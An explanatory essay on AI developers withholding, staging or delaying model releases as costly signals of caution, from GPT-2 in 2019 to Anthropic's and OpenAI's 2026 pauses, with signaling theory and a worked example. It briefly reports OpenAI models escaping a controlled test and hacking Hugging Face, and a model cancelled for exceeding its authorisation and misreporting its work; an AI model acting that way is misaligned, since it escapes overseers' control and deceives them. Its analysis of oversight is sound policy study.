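# Withheld and staged AI model releases as costly signals of developer caution

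## What it means to hold back a model

AI companies sometimes finish a large model but do not launch it, launch it late, or release only part of it, often citing safety. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the second half of 2026, the two companies announced at least four delays or cancellations between them.

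Outsiders want to know what they can infer about a company when it holds back a model. A launch brings in money, users and prestige, so giving one up seems like something only a cautious developer would do. Economists call an action a costly signal when it is informative because a different sort of actor would lose too much by copying it. Whether holding back a model qualifies depends on what exactly the developer held back, from whom, and for how long, because "we are not releasing it" can describe very different arrangements.

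### What a developer can release, and what it can keep

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it, or train its safeguards away. A developer that publishes the weights (an "open-weight" release) therefore cannot withdraw them later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point when he delayed such a release in July 2025, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

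Most commercial models run only on the developer's computers. Customers send text over the internet and pay for the model's answers. Programmers use this access to build the model into their own products. A chatbot such as ChatGPT works the same way through a web page or app. In both cases the developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor use, block accounts, tighten the safeguards or shut the model off. The developer can't undo harm already done this way, but it can stop further harm.

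A developer can also publish a good deal about a model without releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a long report on the model's abilities and test results, was the company's first for a model it did not make generally available. Other unreleased models have become famous through their output. Mills (2026) recounted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old problem about prime numbers.

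As that last example also shows, a developer usually keeps using a model it withholds. Employees can use it to write code, do research, and build its successor. Withholding here means not making an existing model available outside the company, whether or not the company uses it internally. This stops outsiders from misusing the model, but it doesn't limit what the model might do on the developer's own network. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

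### Six ways of holding back

Press coverage tends to conflate different ways of holding back a model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), to announce a delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reported a delay in training. In the essay's key passage, copied to the discussion forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes of having "delayed the pretraining of our next model". A pause in releases and a delay in training are compatible, since a model must be trained before it can be released. But a company that withholds a finished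 model gives up different things from one that has yet to start training.

Holding back a model can mean six different acts. The oldest is the **staged release**, in which the developer publishes a model in steps, for example smaller versions first, with time between steps to watch for harm. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, whose versions differed in their number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). According to OpenAI's timeline, the 124-million version came out in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1,558-million version in November. The public therefore had a version from the start but waited about nine months for the strongest one. OpenAI had the full model throughout and shared it with four research organisations, one of which studied how terrorists might misuse it. In August, OpenAI warned that a partner's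 findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan for releasing the full model.

Unannounced withholding, in which a developer has a working model and does not tell the public, is harder to see. The company can use the model as much as it likes, while everyone outside goes without it for no stated period. Anthropic did not launch an early version of Claude in 2022, and outsiders learned of the decision only later. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. People at both companies were debating whether to never release future frontier models (the most capable ones of their time). But every model spends some time unannounced. Anthropic's employees began using an early Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company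 announced it. From outside, an ordinary gap for testing looks the same as a decision to hold back.

Under restricted access, a developer gives a model only to chosen partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure and limited them to cybersecurity work. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic set no date for a general release of Mythos Preview, though it released a safer version of Mythos in June. Mythos Preview was widely used inside the company from February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems.

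When a developer delays a launch, it withholds a model from everyone outside the company but still intends to release it. The wait may be short. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI's open-weight model was a week from launch in July 2025 when Altman postponed it without a new date. The company published it in early August. A year later, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. "Critical" is a level in the company's Preparedness Framework, a published safety framework that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and let the rest continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).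 It said from the outset that it would release Astra eventually, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) dates GPT-6 Astra's launch to early September.

A cancelled launch has no later release date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. According to a Reuters story published by Geo News as *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar on staying within its authorisation or on telling users what work it had done. The public lost that model for good, but it already had GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the difference between the two versions. Jain described the bar for models that ship to users as extremely high. Her remarks do not make clear whether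 employees could keep using the cancelled model.

Delayed training differs from all of these because nobody, including the developer, has the finished model. Training begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then improves by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that August on the latest models it intended to launch. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold, with no end date, while smaller runs went ahead. Anthropic moved pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, with a further delay to follow if its safety work had not progressed enough.

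A company that delays training can still use its existing models. Amodei set a limit on that too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Such limits on internal use are rare among the cases here, but they matter because a developer that withholds a model from customers while its own researchers use it every day gives up sales and keeps much of the model's other benefits.

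### Who is watching, and what they would do

Rival developers have the most immediate use for the information. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so each has to worry that it will lose its place if it pauses. A company that believed its competitor was cautious could slow down with less fear, but it could also take the chance to pull ahead, which makes caution risky to display. Anthropic gave this worry as a reason for weakening its own rules in February 2026, saying that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards. Some developers have still followed a rival's example. By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington explicitly adopted staged release after GPT-2. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused some of its work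 only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Governments have to decide how much to inspect AI developers and how much to require of them. The European Union gained powers in August 2026 to examine models before their release there, restrict their sale and fine their makers, and a bill in the US Congress would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The White House was also working on a process for evaluating models before launch. If officials thought a developer was cautious, they might accept its test results, clear its models sooner and send inspectors elsewhere. Otherwise, they would want mandatory tests and on-site inspectors.

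Customers have to decide how much of their business to entrust to a model. A bank that trusts a developer's caution may give the model access to more of its systems and accept a late upgrade, while a bank that doesn't will run its own tests or buy from someone else. But customers' reactions to an announcement can be hard to interpret. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic restricted Mythos, German banks consulted the authorities and cybersecurity experts about the risks. That suggests the banks took the model's abilities seriously, but it reveals little about what they thought of Anthropic, because a company can be right about a danger without being careful.

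Staff know more than any of these groups, and they can leave. Amodei writes in his essay that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks them to tell this to the employers they turned down, who then "become much more interested" in the practice. Employees who believe the leadership is cautious have reason to stay and raise problems internally, but they may resign or call a journalist if they stop believing it. Some of the researchers and employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

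The public comes last because it has the least evidence to judge by. People who trusted a developer might use its products more freely and press their representatives less for new laws. Members of the public have also been able to buy Anthropic's shares since its stock-market debut on 19 November 2026. A buyer might accept lower sales this quarter from a company that seemed likely to avoid a disaster.

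None of these groups can settle the matter by asking the developer. A careless company can publish the same statements about its safety practices as a careful one, just as easily, and either one gains if readers believe them. Most of the facts that would distinguish the two are known only inside the company. Under StanislavKrym's post about the Anthropic delay, a commenter with the username Archimedes asked whether there was any way to know that it was not "safety-washing", and suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have moved its computers to the next stage anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false statement this public would probably bring out a whistleblower, which is a fair reason to give the statement some weight. But even a sincere developer can be wrong about its own practices. OpenAI had monitored its models for years,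 but it explained only after the Hugging Face break-in that the monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Companies also revise their statements of intent. Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, as Axios noted.

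### The main cases, 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Developer and model | Kind of holding back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Staged release | Published four versions, smallest first |
| 2022 | Anthropic, early Claude | Unannounced withholding | Did not launch the model |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | Delayed launch | Postponed a launch due the following week |
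| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access | Gave the model to selected partners for cybersecurity work |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Delayed launch | Slowed development; launched in September |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, models in training | Delayed training | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks; kept the largest run on hold |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled launch | Dropped a launch planned for October |
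| November 2026 | Anthropic, next model | Delayed training | Moved pretraining from November to January |

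## When a cost makes a signal believable

Someone judging an AI developer is in much the same position as an employer interviewing a stranger. Any applicant can claim to be good at the job, and the employer may find out the truth only months after hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when something the applicant does beforehand, such as getting a degree, can make that claim believable. Political scientists later used the same reasoning to study how states convince each other that they will or won't fight. The reasoning requires more than an expensive act, because expense alone proves nothing.

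### Degrees and job applicants

Spence imagines two groups of workers, one worth 1 each to the employer and the other worth 2 each. The employer can't tell which group a worker belongs to, but can see how much education the worker has. In the example, education makes nobody more productive, but it does cost money, time and effort. An amount y of education costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker only y/2.

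If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, each worker will get either y* or no education, since any other amount adds cost without raising pay. The raise is 1 for everybody, so workers get the education only if it costs them less than 1. It costs low-productivity workers y*, so they turn it down if y* is above 1. It costs high-productivity workers y*/2, so they accept if y* is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, the signal therefore separates the two groups, and the employer judges every applicant correctly. At 1.5, for instance, getting the education leaves a high-productivity worker 0.25 ahead but would leave a low-productivity worker 0.5 behind. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody gains by acting differently and nothing the employer sees contradicts the rule.

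If education cost both groups the same, it would not show which group a worker belonged to. The raise would cover the cost for everyone or for no one, and making the education more expensive would not change that. For Spence, a signal can remain informative only if it costs less to those who have the hidden trait. Likewise, if an AI company gives up a billion dollars in sales, observers learn about its caution only if a reckless company would have found the same sacrifice harder to bear.

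A difference in costs is necessary for a signal to work, but not sufficient. Suppose half the workers have ability 1 and half have ability 2, and the employer assumes an ability of 1 for anyone without a degree and the average, 1.5, for anyone with one. A degree then raises pay by 0.5. If it costs even the weaker workers less than that, everyone gets one (a pooling equilibrium). The employer can't use it to tell the groups apart, but a worker who skips it loses the raise. Safety delays could become similarly uninformative and hard to skip if customers and officials came to expect one before every big launch.

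The available signals also have to be the right size. Spence considers education that comes only in blocks of 1 and 3 units. The large block costs able workers more than the raise is worth, and the small one doesn't distinguish them from anyone else. An AI company would have the same problem if it could choose only between a two-week pause, which almost any rival could match, and scrapping its main product, which would be too costly for almost any company. Staged release and restricted access are intermediate options.

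Signals are harder to learn from in the AI industry than in the job market. Spence's employer hires many people and then watches them work, so it can correct mistaken beliefs about what a signal means. Observers of AI developers have had only a few prominent cases since 2019, and they may never find out whether a given company was cautious. Spence also chose job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, whereas the leading AI companies face the same observers every few months. This gives the companies more reason to keep their word, but it also gives a reckless company more to gain from one convincing display of caution.

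### Tied hands and sunk costs

A government that threatens war wants others to believe it whether or not it is bluffing. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can send easily, from indices, which are too costly to fake or too closely tied to the state's basic characteristics. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, equates these with what scholars now call "cheap talk" and "costly signals". Spence borrowed Jervis's words but changed their meaning. In Spence's paper, an index is something a person cannot alter, such as age, and a signal is something they can alter, such as education. A costly signal in the modern sense is therefore closer to Jervis's index. In Jervis's terms, a press release about a delayed model is a signal, and the months of lost sales are an index.

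*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a leader to make a threat costly. The leader can tie hands, by making a public commitment that the audience at home will punish the leader for breaking, or sink costs, by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops. Tying hands is costly only if the leader breaks the commitment, while sunk costs are lost either way. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon found it puzzling, though, that the logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't seem to operate in every real case.

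An AI developer ties its hands when it publishes a safety framework and promises to stop at a certain point. How tightly the promise binds the company depends on who would punish it for breaking the promise, and on whether it can rewrite the promise first. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, the penalty was whatever it lost in trust, staff or customers. If it lost little, the promise had never been much of a signal. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a work on security commitments, argues that states, too, avoid tying their hands because they want to stay flexible.

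Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing an army costs money regardless of the outcome but also raises the chance of winning a war. When a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Delaying a launch similarly loses the developer sales but gives it extra weeks to fix faults, which may lead to a better product. The more a company gains from the delay itself, the less a reckless one loses by pretending that the delay was for safety.

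### Reassuring a rival

Fearon's leaders want to look tough, whereas a developer that holds back a model wants to look safe to deal with. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how distrustful states can reassure each other, and applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd found that trustworthy states can do this with costly signals if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A risky concession leaves a state exposed, and a state that plans to cheat has less reason to accept that exposure than one that badly wants cooperation. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of these effects.

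For AI companies, the risky concession is to slow down first. A cautious company wants everyone to slow down and may risk its lead for a chance at that. A reckless company would rather race ahead while the others wait, so it values a joint slowdown less. Kydd's result depends on this difference, which might not hold. A reckless company could also take the risk, announcing a short pause in the hope of drawing a rival into a longer one.

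Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is more pessimistic about reassurance than Kydd. Yoder notes that a credible signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be costly for an honest one. Governments that are willing to fight can often find signals that are costly only for dishonest senders, but those that want to reassure usually can't, because their concessions leave even honest senders vulnerable. Some honest governments therefore send no signal. Likewise, an AI company that launches on schedule may be cautious but afraid of falling behind.

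Yoder also warns that states with hostile aims often cooperate while others are strong enough to constrain them, and may stop once they have gained power. Similarly, an AI company that holds back when regulators are watching, or when it has little to lose, may behave differently once it leads the market. Receivers can also misread which issue a sender cares about. A company might withhold a model because it fears lawsuits or doesn't want competitors to study it, but say that it was protecting the public. Outsiders can't tell from the withholding alone which motive is the real one.

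### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this literature to AI. It listed the four mechanisms that Quek derived in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by extending Fearon's pair. Quek classified costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does afterwards.

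| | Same whatever the sender does later | Depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Quek's example of an installment cost is a nuclear base abroad. The money for building it is sunk, but the host country knows that the owner will also have to keep paying for guards, maintenance and staff. A reducible cost is one the sender can offset by following through. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States evacuated military families from its base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was a nuisance if peace held, but it would have reduced the harm to Americans in a war, so it made the threat of war more believable.

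CSET's AI examples are public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification of AI systems (installment costs) and research into more interpretable models (reducible costs). Its summary defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That describes tied hands well, but a sunk cost is the same whether or not the sender backs down. The definition also omits Spence's condition that a signal must cost more for senders who lack the quality they claim to have. Without that condition, readers can't use the list of mechanisms to tell whether a given signal is informative.

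The six kinds of holding back fit into the scheme roughly as follows.

| Kind of holding back | What the developer gives up | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Users and attention that the full model would have drawn | Installment costs |
| Unannounced withholding | Sales, for as long as the model stays secret | Installment costs, with no hands tied |
| Restricted access | Sales to everyone except the partners | Installment costs, less what the partners pay |
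| Delayed launch | Sales during the delay | Installment costs, plus tied hands if the company names a condition for launching |
| Cancelled launch | All sales of that version | Closest to sunk costs |
| Delayed training | Time against rivals, and the use of any computers left idle | Installment costs, plus tied hands if the company names a date |

The table leaves out the money the developer spent on training the model because that money is gone whether or not the company launches, so it can't show why the company chose one over the other. A company that cancels a launch still has the weights and could change its mind, so only the sales it has already missed are a sunk cost. Safety work done during a delay is partly a reducible cost, since the company benefits from better safeguards if it later launches with them.

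Most of these costs come in installments, the category in which CSET placed Anthropic's handling of the early Claude in 2022. Their weakness is that the sender can stop incurring them at any time, as a developer does when it ends a delay by launching the model. Quek suggests that a sender with this problem may also need to tie its hands. A delay with a published condition, such as passing a named test, should therefore be more believable than an open-ended one, at least if someone outside the company can tell whether the model passed.

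Quek also tested how people react to the four mechanisms. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each person learned that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, incurred through one of the four mechanisms. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
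|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no more convincing than none at all, except when the sender could recover it by following through. Installment costs did worst, and even the high one produced no statistically clear gain in credibility over a free threat. If people judge AI companies the same way, a brief delay will persuade hardly anyone. But the study was about threats of war, and its participants knew the exact cost, while the public almost never knows what withholding a model costs the developer. The study also measured what people believe, and a reckless company may be able to persuade them too.

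### A worked example

A made-up example shows how withholding a model can separate cautious developers from reckless ones, and how easily it can stop doing so. Half of all developers are cautious and half are reckless, and observers know this but can't tell which type a given company is. Every developer has a finished model that would earn 100 if launched. Cautious developers value avoiding the harm from a launch at 60, and reckless developers value it at 0. A reputation for caution is worth 70 times the probability, in observers' eyes, that the developer is cautious, so it is worth 70 if they are sure and 35 if they think the odds are even. Suppose for now that observers treat any launch as proof of recklessness, so a developer that launches earns 100 and gains nothing from reputation.

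Start with observers who believe that only cautious developers withhold. Withholding then brings the full 70 in reputation.

- A cautious developer gets 60 + 70 = 130 by withholding and 100 by launching. It withholds, and is 30 better off.
- A reckless developer gets 0 + 70 = 70 by withholding and 100 by launching. It launches, because withholding would leave it 30 worse off.

The observers turn out to be right, and the signal separates the two types of developer, as in Spence's model. Both types give up 100 in revenue by withholding, but a cautious developer also avoids harm that it counts as 60. Leaving reputation aside, withholding therefore costs the cautious developer 100 − 60 = 40 and the reckless one 100. The reward of 70 falls between the two, so only the cautious developer withholds. If the model were harmless, there would be no harm to avoid, and both types would make the same calculation.

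Now suppose that withholding a model also makes headlines, and that the publicity is worth 50 to any developer, whatever its type. (Whether real companies benefit like this is a matter of evidence, which the numbers can't settle.) If observers still took withholding as proof of caution, a reckless developer would get 70 + 50 = 120 by withholding, which beats 100. But if every reckless developer withheld, observers would be back to even odds, reputation would be worth only 35, and withholding would bring 35 + 50 = 85. Some would go back to launching. Things settle where a reckless developer does equally well either way. Writing p for the probability that a developer that withholds is cautious:

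70p + 50 = 100, so p = 50/70, or about 0.71.

The share of reckless developers that withhold, r, has to produce exactly this belief. Out of 100 developers, all 50 cautious ones withhold, since they now get 60 + 50 + 50 = 160 by doing so. So do 50r of the reckless ones. Therefore

p = 50 / (50 + 50r) = 1 / (1 + r),

and setting this equal to 50/70 gives r = 0.4. Of the 70 developers that withhold, 50 are cautious and 20 are reckless. An observer who sees a model held back should still raise their estimate, but from 0.5 to 0.71 instead of to 1.

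With publicity at 65, observers may learn nothing from a withheld release. If every developer withholds, observers' belief stays at 0.5, and a reckless developer gets 35 + 65 = 100, the same as it would get from launching. It therefore gains nothing by launching, so all developers can withhold, even though each gives up a launch worth 100.

A less valuable launch has the same effect without any publicity. If the model would have earned only 35, a reckless developer can give that up for the 35 in reputation it gains when everyone withholds. This is the capability-limited case, where the model isn't good enough or the company can't serve it to many users.

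| Launch would earn | Publicity from withholding | Cautious developers that withhold | Reckless developers that withhold | Belief after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | All | None | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | All | 40% | 0.71 |
| 100 | 65 | All | All | 0.5 |
| 35 | 0 | All | All | 0.5 |

The signal's credibility depends on the developer's net sacrifice, which is the launch revenue minus whatever the developer gains from the publicity. With these values, the signal separates fully when the net sacrifice is at least 70 and pools when it is 35 or less. In between, observers' belief that a developer that withholds is cautious equals the net sacrifice divided by 70. Above 130, even a cautious developer launches. "Cautious" here means willing to give up more than others to avoid harm, but only up to that limit, so seeing a developer withhold one model doesn't establish that it would withhold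 a model worth twice as much.

The result also depends on the assumption that a launch proves recklessness. If everyone launches under the original numbers, observers learn nothing from a launch, so they stay at even odds and each developer gets 100 + 35 = 135. A cautious developer that withheld would get at most 130, even if it convinced everyone that it was cautious. So nobody withholds, and this too is an equilibrium. Spence also found more than one equilibrium in the job market, where several rules for reading a signal can each produce the behavior that confirms them. Cautious developers may all be launching because nobody expects them to withhold.

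The example treated the value of publicity as fixed, but in practice it depends on how observers react. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) studies how AI developers signal that their work benefits society, and expects such signals to become less informative over time. Once people reward a signal, others will look for ways to collect the reward without doing what the signal stands for. Rosenstock illustrates this with the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if regulators cleared models faster for any company that had once delayed a launch, reckless companies would soon delay a launch just to qualify.

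Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle can't do the same. Harmless frogs, by contrast, can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A bare announcement that a company is withholding a dangerous model is closer to the frog's colours, because a company with a mediocre model can make the same announcement. Results from testers the company doesn't control would be harder to copy.

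Rosenstock is also sceptical of trying to read intentions, especially a company's. The employees who write ethical principles may be sincere while the company's incentives push it to act against them. This is a fair objection to sorting developers into cautious and reckless types, but the sorting is still useful if "cautious" describes what a company will do under commercial pressure, regardless of how its staff feel.

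### The argument in five premises

The case for treating a withheld model as good evidence of caution rests on five premises:

1. The developer had a model that it could have launched.
2. Launching it would have paid, on balance.
3. Safety was the reason for holding it back.
4. A less cautious developer in the same position would have launched it.
5. Observers can check the first four.

A developer gives up nothing by withholding a model it could not have launched, perhaps because the model was unreliable or so expensive to run that the company could have served only a few customers. Its announcement is then cheap talk, even if it is sincere. Similarly, delaying training is a costly signal only if the company was ready and able to start.

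Suppose instead that the model worked but launching it would have earned the company less than withholding it. The launch might have taken customers from a product the company already sold, attracted lawsuits, or brought in less than the publicity from withholding was worth. Any profit-seeking company would then have held the model back. This comparison has to leave out the value the developer itself puts on avoiding harm and the reputation for caution it hopes to earn. The cautious developer in the worked example ends up better off by withholding, but the signal is still believable because a company that didn't care about the harm would have been worse off.

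If a company holds back a model for reasons other than safety, the sacrifice may be real, but it is evidence of something else, such as patience or a fear of being copied. Companies often have both commercial and safety reasons for the same delay. The useful test is then whether the company would have held the model back for safety alone.

The premise that a less cautious developer would act differently is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when everything the company says is true. Suppose a model keeps deleting its owner's files. A company that withholds it for safety gives up real revenue, but the most reckless company in the industry would withhold it too. The same is true when a law forbids the launch. Restraint can distinguish cautious developers from reckless ones only if the danger falls mostly on other people and the developer is free to ignore it.

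If observers can't check these premises, they have only the developer's word that it is cautious, though it may be as cautious as it says. Checking one premise doesn't settle the others. A partner that has used the model can confirm that it works, but probably doesn't know whether launching it would have made money.

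## Staged release: GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page in prose that mostly made sense, such as a news story about English-speaking unicorns. But even on familiar subjects like Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

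OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which commentators have attached to GPT-2 ever since. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but said withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

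In February, OpenAI committed itself to very little. It promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months, and it set no test that the model had to pass before release. It did not announce its plan to release larger versions in stages until May.

### Critics and defenders

The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected some of the reactions on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, told OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, that the company was doing the "opposite of open" and obstructing science. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the announcement a "win-win-win for OpenAI".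 Riedl wrote that the work was good, but that secrecy inflated its importance and prevented replication, and that OpenAI got to talk about saving the world.

Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, defended the people accused of seeking publicity but took the charge seriously. Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, noted that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, so it clearly wanted coverage. As a non-profit, it could also expect coverage to bring in donations. Lowe found it easy to believe that OpenAI cared about the social impact of its research, but only because he knew many of the people involved, while everyone else had to take OpenAI at its word.

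The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised how it did so. A few journalists could try the full model before the announcement, but academics could not. This led to headlines about a robot apocalypse and left independent researchers unable to judge the danger. OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a proper risk assessment. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it, because nobody could issue a fix for fake news and OpenAI had given no date for publishing the model.

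More broadly, the EFF worried that other companies would copy OpenAI. Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier, and much research had followed. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to withhold their work, and the EFF feared that OpenAI's example would let them use safety as a respectable excuse for secrecy.

Those who wanted OpenAI to hold the model back mostly conceded that it could not do so for long. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, expected a copy to appear online within a few months. Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Fake comments to the American government against net neutrality had been easy to spot because their wording was nearly identical, but a model like GPT-2 could word each one differently. A delay would give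 lawmakers some chance to respond. Zelikman also thought it better to have the argument over a fairly harmless model than to wait for a dangerous one.

### Four releases and what OpenAI learned between them

From May 2019, OpenAI combined staged release with sharing the larger models privately with research partners. In August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) described both practices as worth repeating. OpenAI's stated view of the risks changed during the release.

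| Release (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | People might misuse the full model at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | People found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

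OpenAI reported in August that, in a test by Cornell University researchers, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the model's better attempts, as a propagandist would. In a later comparison, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. The last doubling in size had therefore added little credibility, and OpenAI said in November that this made it more inclined to release the full model.

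Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and showed that they could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI had written in August that a practical detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI acknowledged was not enough to use the detector without other checks.

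OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code or instructions for doing so. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A competent spammer would have been unlikely to discuss such work openly. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) listed code completion, grammar help and question-answering for medicine among the beneficial uses people had found for the smaller versions.

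These results didn't clearly support release. Extremists could adapt the model, and detection fell short of OpenAI's own standard, yet OpenAI published the full version on roughly the schedule it had given in August. That may well have been the right decision, since the full version seemed to add little danger. But OpenAI had never said which findings would make it stop, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the studies had influenced the decision.

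### Copying the model

In February, Howard had estimated what copying GPT-2 would cost. The original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so a model ten times larger would need about 80. Renting those for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for about $20,000. Howard expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

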